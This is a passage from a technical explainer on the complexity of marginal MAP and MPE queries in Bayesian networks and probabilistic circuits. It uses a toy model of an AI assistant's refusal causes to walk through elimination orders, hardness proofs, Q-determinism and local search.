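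The order can change the width even in a tiny network. *Approximating MAP using Local Search* (Park and Darwiche, 2013) lists all six orders for a network of three variables, A, B and C. A is linked directly to B and C, which are not linked to each other, as when one cause has two effects. Orders that eliminate A first have width 2, because this step multiplies tables that together mention all three variables. The other four orders start by eliminating B or C, which involves only that variable and A, and have width 1.

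The treewidth of a network is the smallest width that any order achieves, here 1. An algorithm for the MPE or the probability of evidence can use the best order it can find, because exchanging two sums or two maxima never changes the result. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so programs usually rely on rules of thumb such as min-fill, which at each step eliminates the variable whose removal creates the fewest new links between the others.

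Treewidth matters for other algorithms too. The exponential time hypothesis is, roughly, the widely held assumption that solving SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If it is true, no algorithm for arbitrary networks can compute probabilities given evidence in polynomial time when the networks' treewidth has no limit.

### Exchanging a sum and a maximum

A marginal MAP query contains both sums and maxima, and the order of a sum and a maximum matters. In the refusal example, suppose the algorithm maximises out C before it sums out D. It first multiplies Pr(C) by Pr(D | C) and keeps the largest entry for each detail. That entry is 0.02 for each of a, b and c (with "safety rule" as the cause), 0.04 for d ("misreading") and 0.90 for e ("none"). The algorithm then multiplies these entries by Pr(refusal | D), which turns the entry for e into 0, and adds up the rest to get 0.10.

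The correct value is 0.06. An explanation has to name one cause regardless of the detail. The wrong order gives a larger number because it involves choosing a cause separately for each detail, "safety rule" for three and "misreading" for the fourth, and then adding the results.

Park and Darwiche (2012), in *Solving MAP Exactly using Systematic Search*, prove that this error always goes in the same direction. For any table φ with entries φ(x, y),

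Σₓ max_y φ(x, y) ≥ max_y Σₓ φ(x, y)

The left side is at least as large as the right because, for any fixed y, the maximum on the left is at least φ(x, y) for each x. The left side is therefore at least Σₓ φ(x, y) for every y, including the one that makes the right side largest. The two sides are equal only if a single value of y is best for every x, and in the example no single cause is best for every detail.

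It follows that variable elimination with an arbitrary order gives an upper bound on the marginal MAP value. Whenever the order has an explained variable immediately before a summed-out one, one can exchange the two, and each exchange either lowers the final number or leaves it unchanged. Repeating this moves all the summed-out variables to the front, and the number is then correct. The number also can't exceed the probability of evidence, because the largest of several non-negative entries is never greater than their sum. Any order therefore gives a value p that satisfies

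max over q of Pr(q, e) ≤ p ≤ Pr(e)

In the example, p equals Pr(e), the loosest value possible, because each detail has only one possible cause and maximising over C discards nothing. Park and Darwiche expect a tighter bound from an order that is closer to a valid one. Even a loose bound can be useful. If p is 0.10, no explanation has a joint probability with the output above 0.10, and showing this requires only the order that needs the least computation. Search algorithms for marginal MAP use the same bound to discard many candidates at once.

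### Why the explained variables come last

An order is valid for marginal MAP if the algorithm never maximises a variable out of a table that contains a variable it has yet to sum out. Eliminating all the explained variables last guarantees this, but some other orders are valid too. Suppose a summed-out variable E shares a table only with the explained variable C. The algorithm can maximise out another explained variable, D, before it sums out E, provided that no table containing D also contains a variable it has yet to sum out.

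Park (2013), in *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods*, proves that such mixed orders never allow a smaller width, because for every valid order there is another of the same width that eliminates the explained variables last. The proof shows that no sum depends on the result of a maximisation. When a valid order maximises out an explained variable, the table contains only explained variables, and so does the smaller table that results. The next step to use that table therefore also eliminates an explained variable. The algorithm can thus do all the sums first and still form the same tables, so the width does not change.

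The relevant measure for marginal MAP is therefore the constrained width, the smallest width of any order that eliminates every summed-out variable before any explained one. It depends on the query as well as the network, because the choice of explained variables determines which orders are allowed.

Two variables are neighbours if they appear in the same table, and summing out a variable puts all its remaining neighbours in one table. Summing out a connected group of variables therefore puts every explained variable that borders the group in one table. If k explained variables border the group, the constrained width is at least k.

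For example, suppose an unobserved two-valued topic influences 50 two-valued features of a document, and a user asks for the most probable combination of features. No table in the network has more than four entries, and the treewidth is 1. But summing out the topic requires a table over the topic and all 50 features, which has 2⁵¹ entries. Because the topic is unobserved, each feature carries information about all the others, and the table has to represent all of these dependencies together.

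### How much larger the tables become

To measure the effect, Park and Darwiche generated 100 random networks of 100 variables each and estimated their widths with min-fill. They then added variables to the explained set one at a time, recomputing the constrained width each time, until all 100 were explained. The table compares the unconstrained widths with those for 25 explained variables. The table sizes follow from the definition of width, and the memory figures assume eight bytes per entry.

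| | Any order allowed | 25 explained variables last |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 11 to 18 | 22 to 34 |
| Entries in the largest table | 4,096 to 524,288 | 8.4 million to 34 billion |
| Memory for that table | 33 kilobytes to 4.2 megabytes | 67 megabytes to 275 gigabytes |

With 25 explained variables, the average width was above 30, which corresponds to more than two billion entries. Park and Darwiche weighted this average to reflect that computation grows exponentially with width. They described widths from 22 to 34 as ranging from difficult but feasible to far beyond the algorithms and computers of the time. Doubling the memory raises the feasible width by only one.

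Queries with very few or very many explained variables were much easier than those in between. The rule about connected groups may explain this. When there are few explained variables, hardly any can border on the same group of summed-out variables, and when there are many, they break up the summed-out variables into small groups with few neighbours each.

In another experiment, in *Approximating MAP using Local Search*, Park and Darwiche generated 1,000 random networks of 100 variables and explained between 10 and 25 variables that had no parents, because diagnostic questions usually concern such variables. The weighted average width rose from about 13 to 27, so the largest table grew from about 16,000 entries to 268 million. A question about the root causes of an AI system's output has the same form, with the causes at the top of the network, the output at the bottom and the summed-out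 variables in between.

Both experiments are limited evidence about real models. Min-fill does not always find the best order, so the true widths may be smaller, and random networks may lack structure that a designed model has. Park and Darwiche report that the extra computation is needed not only in variable elimination but also in the other main exact methods, which are based on clustering or conditioning. They saw the lack of support for marginal MAP in the commercial software of the time as a practical result.

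### A simple chain that requires exponential tables

The gap between treewidth and constrained width can be very large even in polytrees, where computing the MPE and the probability of evidence takes linear time. Park and Darwiche use a chain S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₙ in which each variable Sᵢ from S₁ onwards also has its own parent Xᵢ. Such a chain could describe a system that updates an internal state S with a new input X at each step. The last state, Sₙ, is the observed output.

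Consider first a query for the most probable values of all the inputs. The algorithm must sum out S₀ to Sₙ₋₁, which form a connected group that borders on every input. Summing out S₀ leaves a table over S₁ and X₁. Summing out S₁ leaves one over S₂, X₁ and X₂, and each further step adds another input until one table contains all n inputs, so the width is n. With 40 inputs and two values per variable, the whole network has only 402 table entries, but the largest table the algorithm forms has 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion.

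Now suppose the query variables are the first half of the inputs and states, X₁ to X₂₀ and S₀ to S₂₀. The algorithm can start at the observed output and sum out the second half of the chain from right to left. Each table it forms has at most three variables, and the result is a table over S₂₀ alone. It can then maximise out the first half, again with at most three variables per table. The width is 2, so the query takes linear time.

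The fast query has 41 explained variables and the slow one has 40, so the number of explained variables is a poor predictor of running time here. In the fast query, S₂₀ separates all the other explained variables from the summed-out ones. In the slow one, the unknown states connect all the inputs, so the best value of each input may depend on the rest.

Including the internal states in the explanation may therefore make a query easier, but it also changes the question and may change which inputs appear in the answer, as the refusal example showed for MPE and marginal MAP.

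### Polytrees and other algorithms

Park and Darwiche prove that marginal MAP is NP-complete on polytrees, so unless P = NP, no algorithm, even one that avoids these large tables, can solve it efficiently on every polytree. The problem is in NP because on a polytree one can score any candidate explanation in linear time by summing out the remaining variables. The difficulty lies in searching through the candidates.

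The proof uses MAXSAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies more than k of the m clauses in a formula. The network is the same chain. S₀ is the number of a clause chosen at random from the m clauses, and each input Xᵢ is the truth value of one variable of the formula, true with probability 1/2. Each later state Sᵢ equals the clause's number until some input satisfies the clause, and is 0 from then on. The evidence is Sₙ = 0, which means the inputs have satisfied the chosen clause.

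An assignment x has probability 1/2ⁿ, and the random clause is one that x satisfies with probability #x/m, where #x is the number of clauses that x satisfies. Summing out the states therefore gives

Pr(x, Sₙ = 0) = #x / (m · 2ⁿ)

The most probable explanation of the final state is the assignment that satisfies the most clauses. The three clauses "x₁", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₂", for example, cannot all be true.

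| x₁ | x₂ | Clauses satisfied | Joint probability with S₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | 2/12 |
| true | false | 2 | 2/12 |
| false | true | 1 | 1/12 |
| false | false | 2 | 2/12 |

If some assignment had satisfied all three clauses, the highest probability would have been 3/12. A marginal MAP algorithm that can distinguish 3/12 from 2/12 can therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

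For larger formulas, the relative difference between m and m − 1 satisfied clauses is small, and an approximate algorithm might miss it. Park and Darwiche make it larger by building q copies of the network and joining them with extra variables that do not affect the probabilities. The score of an explanation is the product of its scores in the copies. If the formula has a solution, the best score is at least (m / (m − 1))^q times what it would be if the formula had none. With 100 clauses, this factor is about 1.01 for one copy and about 23,000 for 1,000 copies.

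The ratio grows exponentially with the number of copies, while the size of the network grows only linearly. Park and Darwiche conclude that on polytrees it is NP-hard to approximate marginal MAP within a factor of 2^(Nᵋ), where N is the size of the network and ε is any constant with 0 ≤ ε < 1. If ε is 1/2 and N is 10,000, for example, this factor is 2¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

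### Approximation when variables have few values

de Campos (2010), in *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks*, proves what looks like the opposite. He gives an algorithm that finds an explanation whose probability is at least M / (1 + r), where M is the highest probability of any explanation and r is any positive number the user chooses. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the network and in 1/r, provided that the treewidth and the number of values per variable both stay below fixed limits. Polytrees with bounded numbers of values and parents meet this condition.

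The two theorems are consistent because they cover different networks. In the MAXSAT network, each state variable needs m + 1 values, one for each of the m clauses and one for "satisfied", so the number of values grows with the formula. De Campos addresses the apparent contradiction and observes that in many applications the number of values does not increase with the number of variables.

His algorithm shows why this number matters. It moves along the chain from left to right, building partial explanations that assign values to the first few inputs. For each one, it stores a list of the joint probabilities of those input values with each possible value of the current state. If one list is at least as large as another in every position, the algorithm discards the other. Later steps only multiply and add non-negative numbers, so the discarded list could never lead to a higher probability.

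This step alone gives an exact algorithm, but the number of surviving lists may still grow exponentially. The approximate version therefore divides the space of possible lists into cells and keeps one list per cell. Within a cell, the values in each position differ by at most a small factor, chosen so that the errors over the whole network multiply to no more than 1 + r. Covering the range of possible probabilities takes only polynomially many divisions per position, so lists with two positions need only polynomially many cells. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the list, and in the MAXSAT network each list has m + 1 positions.

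Replacing each many-valued state with several two-valued variables does not avoid the problem. A state with 101 values needs seven such variables, which must all appear in the same tables, so the treewidth rises instead. Park and Darwiche measure width by the size of the largest table, which reduces the two conditions in de Campos's theorem to one. By this measure, the treewidth of the MAXSAT chain is at least 2 · log₂(m + 1), which is about 13 for 100 clauses and has no upper limit as the formula grows.

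Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can still allow for a lot of computation. For networks in general, de Campos bounds the number of cells by a polynomial whose exponent is z^(w+1), where z is the largest number of values any variable can take and w is the treewidth. At a treewidth of 2, the exponent is 8 for two-valued variables and 125 for five-valued ones.

### Exact answers and near ties

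Finding the exact best explanation remains hard under the same restrictions. De Campos proves that marginal MAP is NP-complete even on polytrees in which every variable has two values and at most two parents. His proof starts from the partition problem, which asks whether one can divide a set of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each explained variable determines whether one of the numbers belongs to a chosen group. He sets the probabilities so that, apart from a constant and small rounding errors, an explanation scores

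t · (1 − t), where t = 2^(−(sum of the chosen numbers) / (half of the total))

The score is largest when t is 1/2, which happens exactly when the chosen numbers add up to half of the total. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, choosing only 3 gives a score of 0.25, choosing 1 and 3 gives about 0.239, and choosing only 2 gives about 0.233.

With larger numbers, the best explanation may be only slightly better than the next best. If half of the total is one million, a group whose sum is off by 1 scores within one part in a trillion of an exact division. The hard cases involve far larger numbers and even closer scores. An exact algorithm has to distinguish these scores, but an approximate one can ignore the differences, so the same networks can be hard to solve exactly and easy to approximate.

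Near ties of this kind hardly matter to someone who only wants a highly probable explanation, but they do matter if the content of the explanation is important. In the example, choosing 3 scores 0.25, as does choosing 1 and 2, although the two explanations disagree about every variable. A guarantee about an explanation's probability therefore does not guarantee that it resembles the best one. Kwisthout treats resemblance to the best explanation as a separate kind of approximation.

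Marginal MAP remains hard when the graph is simplified further to a tree, in which every variable has at most one parent. De Campos shows that it is NP-hard even for a naive Bayes model, a tree in which one class variable is the parent of all the features, as in simple spam filters. The query asks for the most probable combination of features with the class summed out, and the proof uses a class variable with twice as many values as a formula has clauses. Marginal MAP is still NP-hard on trees when every variable has at most five values, including on some trees shaped like a hidden Markov model.

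| Type of network | Marginal MAP with a threshold | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Any Bayesian network | NP^PP-complete | NP-hard within any factor |
| Polytrees, any number of values | NP-complete | NP-hard within 2^(Nᵋ) |
| Trees, any number of values | NP-complete | NP-hard within 2^(Nᵋ) |
| Polytrees, two values and at most two parents | NP-complete | Polynomial time within 1 + r |
| Trees, at most five values | NP-complete | Polynomial time within 1 + r |

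Many queries on such networks are much easier than the worst case. De Campos points out that the exponential running time depends on how many explained variables are "visible" to one another. Two variables are visible to each other if a path connects them without passing through another explained or observed variable. If the explained variables are scattered at random in a tree, few are likely to be visible to each other, so he expects his exact algorithm to run very fast.

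He also compared the algorithm with SamIam, an existing program for Bayesian networks. One set of tests used 18 queries on a 27-variable insurance network, with about 15,000 candidate explanations in a typical query. On the queries that SamIam solved, the exact algorithm kept an average of 338 lists and took an average of 8.9 seconds per query, while SamIam took 1,492 seconds.

Trees of two-valued variables may be easier still. In *Almost No News on the Complexity of MAP in Bayesian Networks*, de Campos (2020) reports experiments on these trees and writes that the results may suggest marginal MAP is tractable in some special cases.

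## Model structures that make queries easy

Restricting a Bayesian network to a tree makes the MPE and the probability of evidence easy to compute, but marginal MAP stays hard. Another approach is to restrict the calculation rather than the graph of variables. A probabilistic circuit represents a distribution as the sums and products that compute it, and how these are arranged determines which queries take linear time.

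### Circuits of sums and products

A probabilistic circuit is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node. An input node depends on a single variable. In the examples here, it is an indicator such as [D = a], which equals 1 if D has the value a and 0 otherwise. A product node multiplies the values of the nodes directly below it, called its children. A sum node takes a weighted sum of its children's values. The value of the top node, or root, is the probability of the variable values entered at the input nodes.

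*Probabilistic Circuits*, by Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, presents these circuits as a unifying framework for models with fast inference. The framework covers sum-product networks and Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth. Developers can learn a circuit from data or compile one from an existing model.

The refusal example, with its cause C, detail D and outcome, becomes the following circuit:

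```
SUM (root)
├─ 0.06 ─ PRODUCT
│         ├─ [C = safety rule]
│         ├─ SUM (inner)
│         │   ├─ 1/3 ─ [D = a]
│         │   ├─ 1/3 ─ [D = b]
│         │   └─ 1/3 ─ [D = c]
│         └─ [refuses]
├─ 0.04 ─ PRODUCT
│         ├─ [C = misreading]
│         ├─ [D = d]
│         └─ [refuses]
└─ 0.90 ─ PRODUCT
          ├─ [C = none]
          ├─ [D = e]
          └─ [complies]
```

For a refusal under safety rule b, only the first product is nonzero, so the root's value is 0.06 × 1/3 = 0.02, which matches the original table.

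### Two properties that make marginals fast

A circuit is smooth if the children of each sum node all depend on the same variables. It is decomposable if the children of each product node share no variables. The refusal circuit has both properties.

In a smooth and decomposable circuit, one pass from bottom to top computes the probability of evidence. The algorithm sets the inputs for observed variables to 1 or 0 according to the observation, sets all other inputs to 1, and evaluates each node once. If the evidence is a refusal, [refuses] is 1 and [complies] is 0. The inner sum is 1, the three products are 1, 1 and 0, and the root is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.10.

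The pass gives the right answer because a sum over an unobserved variable can move down through the circuit. At a product node with children f(x) and g(y), decomposability guarantees that

Σ over x and y of f(x) · g(y) = (Σₓ f(x)) · (Σ_y g(y))

At a sum node, one can sum each child separately. The sums eventually reach the inputs, where adding [D = a] over all values of D gives 1.

Without decomposability, a product node might have the children [D = a] and [D = b]. Their product is 0 for every value of D, but the pass would set both to 1 and return 1. Smoothness prevents undercounting. If the third product in the refusal circuit had no input for D, it would contribute 0.90 for each of the five details, or 4.5 in total, but the pass would count the 0.90 only once.

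The pass does a fixed amount of work for each edge, so its running time is linear in the size of the circuit. The refusal circuit has 15 edges.

### Determinism and the MPE

To compute an MPE, the algorithm takes the largest weighted child at each sum node instead of adding the children. With a refusal as evidence, the inner sum node has value 1/3, and the root has value 0.04, the largest of 0.02, 0.04 and 0. Following the chosen branch down from the root gives the explanation, "misreading" with detail d.

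This method requires a third property, determinism, which means that for any complete set of values, at most one child of each sum node is nonzero. The sum then equals its largest term, so replacing it with a maximum doesn't change its value. The refusal circuit is deterministic because each child of the root has a different cause and each child of the inner sum has a different detail.

If a circuit is not deterministic, the method can give the wrong answer. Suppose a sum node mixes two equally weighted components. The first assigns probability 0.6 to detail a and 0.4 to detail b, and the second assigns 0.4 to b and 0.6 to c. The most probable detail is b, with a total of 0.40 against 0.30 each for a and c. But the maximising pass takes the larger component instead of adding the two, so it scores b at only 0.20 and returns a or c.

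Leslin, Trapp and Andraud (2025), in *Hardware-efficient tractable probabilistic inference for TinyML Neurosymbolic AI applications*, ran deterministic circuits with 100 and 180 variables on a small microcontroller. Products of many probabilities can be so small that a computer rounds them to zero, so the researchers replaced each weight with its n-th root and raised the final result to the n-th power. This allowed them to use lower-precision arithmetic, which was 4.3 and 4.7 times faster than double precision on the two circuits. The method is exact for a complete set of values, whose probability in a deterministic circuit is a single product of weights. It also preserves maxima, but it fails for sums of several terms, because the root of a sum is not the sum of the roots.

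### Why marginal MAP needs a stronger property

Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* that summing out variables from a smooth and decomposable circuit takes linear time and preserves both properties. However, it can destroy determinism, because two branches may differ only in the variables summed out. A marginal MAP query needs determinism for the maximisation that follows the summation.

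Suppose the three causes in the refusal circuit have probabilities 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 instead, and someone asks for the most probable outcome. Summing out C and D sets their inputs to 1, which removes the distinction between the first two branches, so both are nonzero for a refusal. A refusal has probability 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, but taking the maximum at the root compares the three branches separately and returns "complies", which has probability 0.45.

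A probabilistic circuit can solve a marginal MAP query in a single pass if it is Q-deterministic, where Q is the set of explained variables. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2021) defines a sum node as Q-deterministic if, for any values of the explained variables, at most one of its children is nonzero after the other variables are summed out. A circuit is Q-deterministic if this holds for every sum node that contains an explained variable. The pass maximises at those nodes and adds at all other sum nodes.

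The refusal circuit is Q-deterministic when Q contains only the cause C. With the original probabilities, the inner sum does not contain C, so it equals 1, and the root takes the larger of 0.06 and 0.04, which gives "safety rule". The circuit is not Q-deterministic when Q contains only the outcome. Q-determinism therefore has to hold separately for each set of explained variables, and n variables have 2ⁿ such sets. Choi and colleagues consider it infeasible to rely on this property when users ask many different marginal MAP queries.

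A naive Bayes model shows that ordinary determinism is not enough to make queries over a subset of the variables easy. Its circuit has one branch for each value of the class, and each branch multiplies an indicator for that value by a separate small sum for each feature. The circuit is smooth, decomposable and deterministic, and its size is proportional to the number of table entries. But de Campos proved that finding the most probable features with the class summed out is NP-hard. The claim by Leslin and colleagues that determinism also makes such queries efficient therefore cannot be true in general unless P = NP.

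If we delete the class indicators from the same circuit, it represents a distribution over only the features. The circuit is still smooth and decomposable but no longer deterministic. Its MPE answers de Campos's query, so computing MPE is NP-hard without determinism.

| Model | Probability of evidence | MPE | Marginal MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Bayesian network | PP-complete | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
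| Smooth and decomposable circuit | Linear time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The same, and deterministic | Linear time | Linear time | NP-complete |
| The same, and Q-deterministic | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time for this Q |

The completeness results are for the threshold versions of the queries. Marginal MAP falls from NP^PP to NP in the second row because, as on polytrees, one pass through the model computes the probability of any candidate explanation.

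### Solving marginal MAP by changing the circuit

Splitting a circuit on every explained variable makes it Q-deterministic. Each split on a two-valued variable rewrites the root as a sum of two branches, one for each value, without changing the distribution. However, each split can double the circuit's size, so 50 splits could multiply it by 2⁵⁰.

Most earlier exact solvers searched through candidate explanations and used bounds to discard some of them. Choi and colleagues instead alternate splitting with pruning, which removes edges that the best explanation does not use. Removing such an edge leaves the probability of the best explanation unchanged and can only lower the probabilities of the others. To find these edges without knowing the best explanation, the algorithm computes an upper bound on the score of any explanation that uses a given edge. If the bound is no higher than the score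 of a candidate already found, the algorithm can remove the edge.

Their small example has two explained variables, X₁ and X₂, and one summed-out variable. The branch for X₁ = 1 has weight 0.6 and mixes two components. The first has weight 0.7 and gives X₂ = 1 probability 0.9, and the second has weight 0.3 and always sets X₂ to 0. A pass that maximises too early returns

0.6 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.558

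This is too high because it uses X₂ = 1 in the first component and X₂ = 0 in the second. The correct scores are 0.378 for X₂ = 1 and 0.222 for X₂ = 0.

Suppose the algorithm already has a candidate with X₁ = 0 that scores 0.256. The edge that allows X₂ = 0 in the first component has a bound of 0.222, so the algorithm removes it. The two components now have different values of X₂, which makes their sum node Q-deterministic. After the algorithm removes one more edge in the other branch, a single pass over the circuit returns the correct maximum, 0.378, without splitting.

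Choi and colleagues tested the solver on circuits learned from 20 benchmark datasets with 16 to 1,556 variables. They randomly divided the variables into explained, observed and summed-out groups and allowed an hour per query. The table shows how many of the 200 queries in each setting the solvers answered.

| Solver | 30% of variables explained | 50% of variables explained |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSPN, an existing search-based solver | 124 | 105 |
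| New solver, choosing splits by the number of pruned edges | 155 | 146 |
| New solver, choosing splits by the expected change in the upper bound | 199 | 187 |

MaxSPN was faster on the easiest queries, often answering them in a few hundredths of a second. On harder queries, the new solver's advantage depended heavily on the rule for choosing splits, and the solver still takes exponential time in the worst case. On a dataset of BBC news articles, the solver with the better rule solved nine of ten queries when 30 per cent of the variables were explained, but only three of ten when 50 per cent were.

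*Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) derives the properties that the original circuit needs for both steps of a marginal MAP query to be efficient. Wang and colleagues extend this approach to other calculations, including some in logic programming and causal inference. *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) uses neural networks to approximate answers to marginal MAP queries.

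### How hard it is to find a close enough circuit

A query that runs in time linear in the circuit's size is still slow if the circuit is exponentially large. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, prove that finding a small circuit is hard in general, even if it only has to be close to the desired distribution. This matters for models of AI systems, which are only approximations anyway.

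The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. For any ε between 0 and 1/4, it is NP-hard to construct a model that computes marginals efficiently and lies within distance ε of a given distribution. This is also true if the model must instead be within 1/8 of the distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure often used in training.

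The proof is a reduction from SAT. Given a formula φ with variables x₁ to xₙ, it adds a variable Y and forms

φ′ = (Y ∧ φ) ∨ (not Y ∧ x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ)

The formula φ′ has exactly one solution with Y false, plus one with Y true for each solution of φ. Let P be the uniform distribution over the solutions of φ′. If φ has no solutions, P gives Y = true a probability of 0. If φ has s ≥ 1 solutions, the probability is s / (s + 1), which is at least 1/2. A model within distance 1/4 of P therefore gives Y = true a probability below 1/4 if φ is unsatisfiable and above 1/4 if it is satisfiable, so computing this marginal would solve SAT.

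The theorem covers every model with efficient marginals, including those not yet invented. But it is about how hard the model is to find, so a small one might exist that no efficient algorithm can find. The proof also relies on an unnormalised input, in which the formula specifies which outcomes are possible but doesn't give their number. A Bayesian network conditioned on an output can have the same form. In a network without evidence, random sampling can estimate the probability of Y, so this proof would not work.

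### Why circuits for the MPE can be much larger

Leland and Choi's second theorem compares circuits that are only decomposable with circuits that are also deterministic. It does not depend on any assumption about P and NP. The proof uses the Sauerhoff function, whose input is an n × n grid of zeros and ones. A grid passes the row test if an odd number of its rows have a sum divisible by 3, and the column test is the same for columns. The function is 1 if the grid passes either test. For example, a 2 × 2 grid with rows 1 1 and 0 0 passes the row test because only the second row's sum, 0, is divisible by 3. It fails the column test because both columns sum to 1.

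Adding a circuit for the row test to one for the column test gives a decomposable circuit that represents a distribution over the passing grids, with a number of edges proportional to n². The root of this circuit is not deterministic, because some grids pass both tests. Any deterministic and decomposable circuit that approximates the distribution to within a total variation distance of about 1/16 must have size exponential in n.

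The proof takes a deterministic circuit that is close to the distribution and removes the grids to which the circuit gives very low probability. The remaining grids define a yes-or-no function that disagrees with the Sauerhoff function on at most a fraction 4ε of all grids, where ε is the distance between the circuit and the distribution. Earlier results show that a deterministic circuit for such a function must be exponentially large when the disagreement is below about 1/4, so the proof works for ε below about 1/16.

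The grid has n² variables, so a circuit with 10,000 variables corresponds to n = 100. The theorem shows that we cannot always make the MPE easy to compute by building a deterministic circuit of reasonable size. It does not rule out computing the MPE of this distribution efficiently by other means.

### Close models can give different explanations

Leland and Choi also examine which query answers change little when a close approximation replaces the model. If two distributions are within distance ε, the probabilities they assign to any evidence differ by less than ε, and so do the joint probabilities of their MPEs. Conditional probabilities can differ by much more.

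Suppose a circuit swaps the probabilities of the two causes in the original refusal example, giving "safety rule" 0.04 and "misreading" 0.06. Its total variation distance from the original distribution is only 0.02. Given a refusal, though, the probability of "safety rule" falls from 60 to 40 per cent, and "misreading" becomes the most probable cause. The error grows tenfold because conditioning on the refusal divides by its probability, 0.10. If an output's probability is less than ε, a model within distance ε can split that probability among the causes in any way.

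A stronger requirement is that every marginal be correct within a factor of 1 + ε, which makes conditional probabilities correct within a factor of (1 + ε)². But Leland and Choi show that this requirement implies a total variation distance of at most ε/2. For ε below 1/2, such a model is therefore at least as hard to find as the ones in their first theorem.

### Choosing the structure in advance

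Someone who builds a model of an AI system can choose its structure to suit the explanations users will need. If each question has a short list of possible answers, a smooth and decomposable circuit is enough. For example, if a refusal has three possible causes, three passes through the circuit give all the scores. The designer does not have to decide in advance which variables to explain, and the circuit can include overlapping components, which a deterministic circuit cannot. However, the most probable explanation (MPE) over all the variables may be hard to compute.

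Scoring every candidate explanation is impractical when explanations assign values to dozens of variables. A designer who knows these variables in advance can make the circuit Q-deterministic for that set, but the circuit may then be exponentially large or fit the system less well. Queries about other variables may still be NP-hard.

The designer also has to decide where the model should be accurate. A circuit trained on all of an assistant's behaviour can fit well overall and still be wrong about the causes of rare refusals, because calculating the probability of a cause given a refusal means dividing by the small probability of a refusal, which magnifies errors. Training the circuit only on refusals avoids this division, so an error of ε in the model changes the probability of any cause by at most ε. This training requires enough recorded refusals with known causes, and the circuit cannot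 estimate how often the assistant refuses.

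## Approximate answers and their guarantees

Looking for the most probable explanation means finding a good candidate and certifying that no other candidate is better, or at least not much better. Certifying can be far harder than finding. Shorvon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case in which all 2ⁿ candidates are equally probable. Each candidate is then a best explanation, so a single guess succeeds. But someone who does not know that the probabilities are equal has to examine nearly every candidate before ruling out a better one.

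Many methods find good candidates quickly. To certify one, a method also needs either an upper bound on the scores of unexamined candidates or a limit on the chance that it missed a better one.

### Local search

Local search finds candidate explanations without guaranteeing that they are optimal. It starts from a guess, compares it with neighbours that differ in the value of one explained variable, and moves to a better one. Park and Darwiche apply it to marginal MAP because it avoids the huge tables that exact elimination often needs. Each candidate gives every explained variable a value, so scoring it only requires computing a probability of evidence. This can be done with any elimination order, so the computation needed for each step depends on the ordinary width instead of the constrained width.

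One computation can even score all the neighbours together. For each value x of a variable X, let the indicator λₓ be 1 if x is the current value and 0 otherwise. If s − X is the current candidate without its value for X, the score of the candidate is

f = Σₓ λₓ · Pr(s − X, x, e)

The derivative of f with respect to λₓ is the score of the neighbour in which X has the value x. Standard inference algorithms can compute all these derivatives in about the time it takes to compute f.

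Park and Darwiche compared local search with two common shortcuts. One keeps only part of the MPE, and the other chooses the most likely value of each explained variable separately. They used 1,000 random networks of 100 variables, with up to 25 parentless variables to explain. They also varied a "bias" parameter. At 0, a variable's parents completely determine its value, and at 0.5, the entries in the network's probability tables are uniformly random. The table shows how many of the 1,000 queries each method answered correctly.

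| Method | Bias 0 | Bias 0.125 | Bias 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep part of the MPE | 999 | 333 | 100 |
| Likeliest value of each variable | 526 | 497 | 817 |
| Taboo search, random start | 181 | 969 | 995 |
| Taboo search, sequential start | 962 | 998 | 1,000 |

Taboo search moves to the best neighbour it has not yet visited, even if that neighbour is worse than the current candidate, so it can leave a local peak. The sequential start fixes the explained variables one at a time, each time choosing the variable and value that are most probable given the values already fixed.

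The MPE shortcut is nearly perfect at bias 0 because the parentless variables then determine all the others. If all the parentless variables are being explained, the sum for each candidate has at most one nonzero term, and the MPE and marginal MAP agree. As the other variables become more random, each sum has more nonzero terms and the shortcut fails more often. Random starts do badly at bias 0, probably because most candidates are incompatible with the evidence and score zero, which gives the search no direction. On a second set of 1,000 networks with a different structure, the MPE shortcut was right on 206 to 858 networks, depending on the bias, while taboo search with a sequential start was right on at least 977.

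The searches were also short. On the second set at bias 0.5, searches with random starts reached their final answer after 12 to 14 network evaluations on average. Hill climbing restarted from a partly random position whenever it reached a peak, but it never improved on the first peak it found.

Park and Darwiche could not compute exact answers on six real networks, so they could only compare the methods with each other. The MPE shortcut did worst on Pigs, a network with more than 400 variables. In all ten queries, its answer was at most a hundredth as probable as the best one found, and hill climbing from that answer did not make up the difference. The sequential start, without hill climbing, matched the best answer in eight of the ten.

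If even the probability of evidence is too hard to compute, local search can use approximate scores. Park and Darwiche obtained these from belief propagation, in which each variable repeatedly sends numerical messages to its neighbours in the graph. Of 59 test networks with known answers, the MPE shortcut solved 9, and hill climbing with some random moves from the same starting point solved 43. In two networks, hill climbing ended with a slightly worse answer than it started with because of errors in the approximate scores.

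If scores are computed exactly, the score of the candidate found by a local search is a lower bound on the best score, but it doesn't show how much higher another candidate might score. Park and Darwiche could count correct answers only because they had also solved the random networks exactly.

### Exact search with upper bounds

Branch-and-bound search adds the missing upper bound. It builds candidates one variable at a time, as branches of a tree, and keeps the best complete candidate found so far. At each branch, it computes an upper bound on the scores of all candidates in that branch. If the bound is no higher than the best score so far, the search discards the branch. Once it has explored or discarded every branch, the best candidate found is guaranteed to be optimal.

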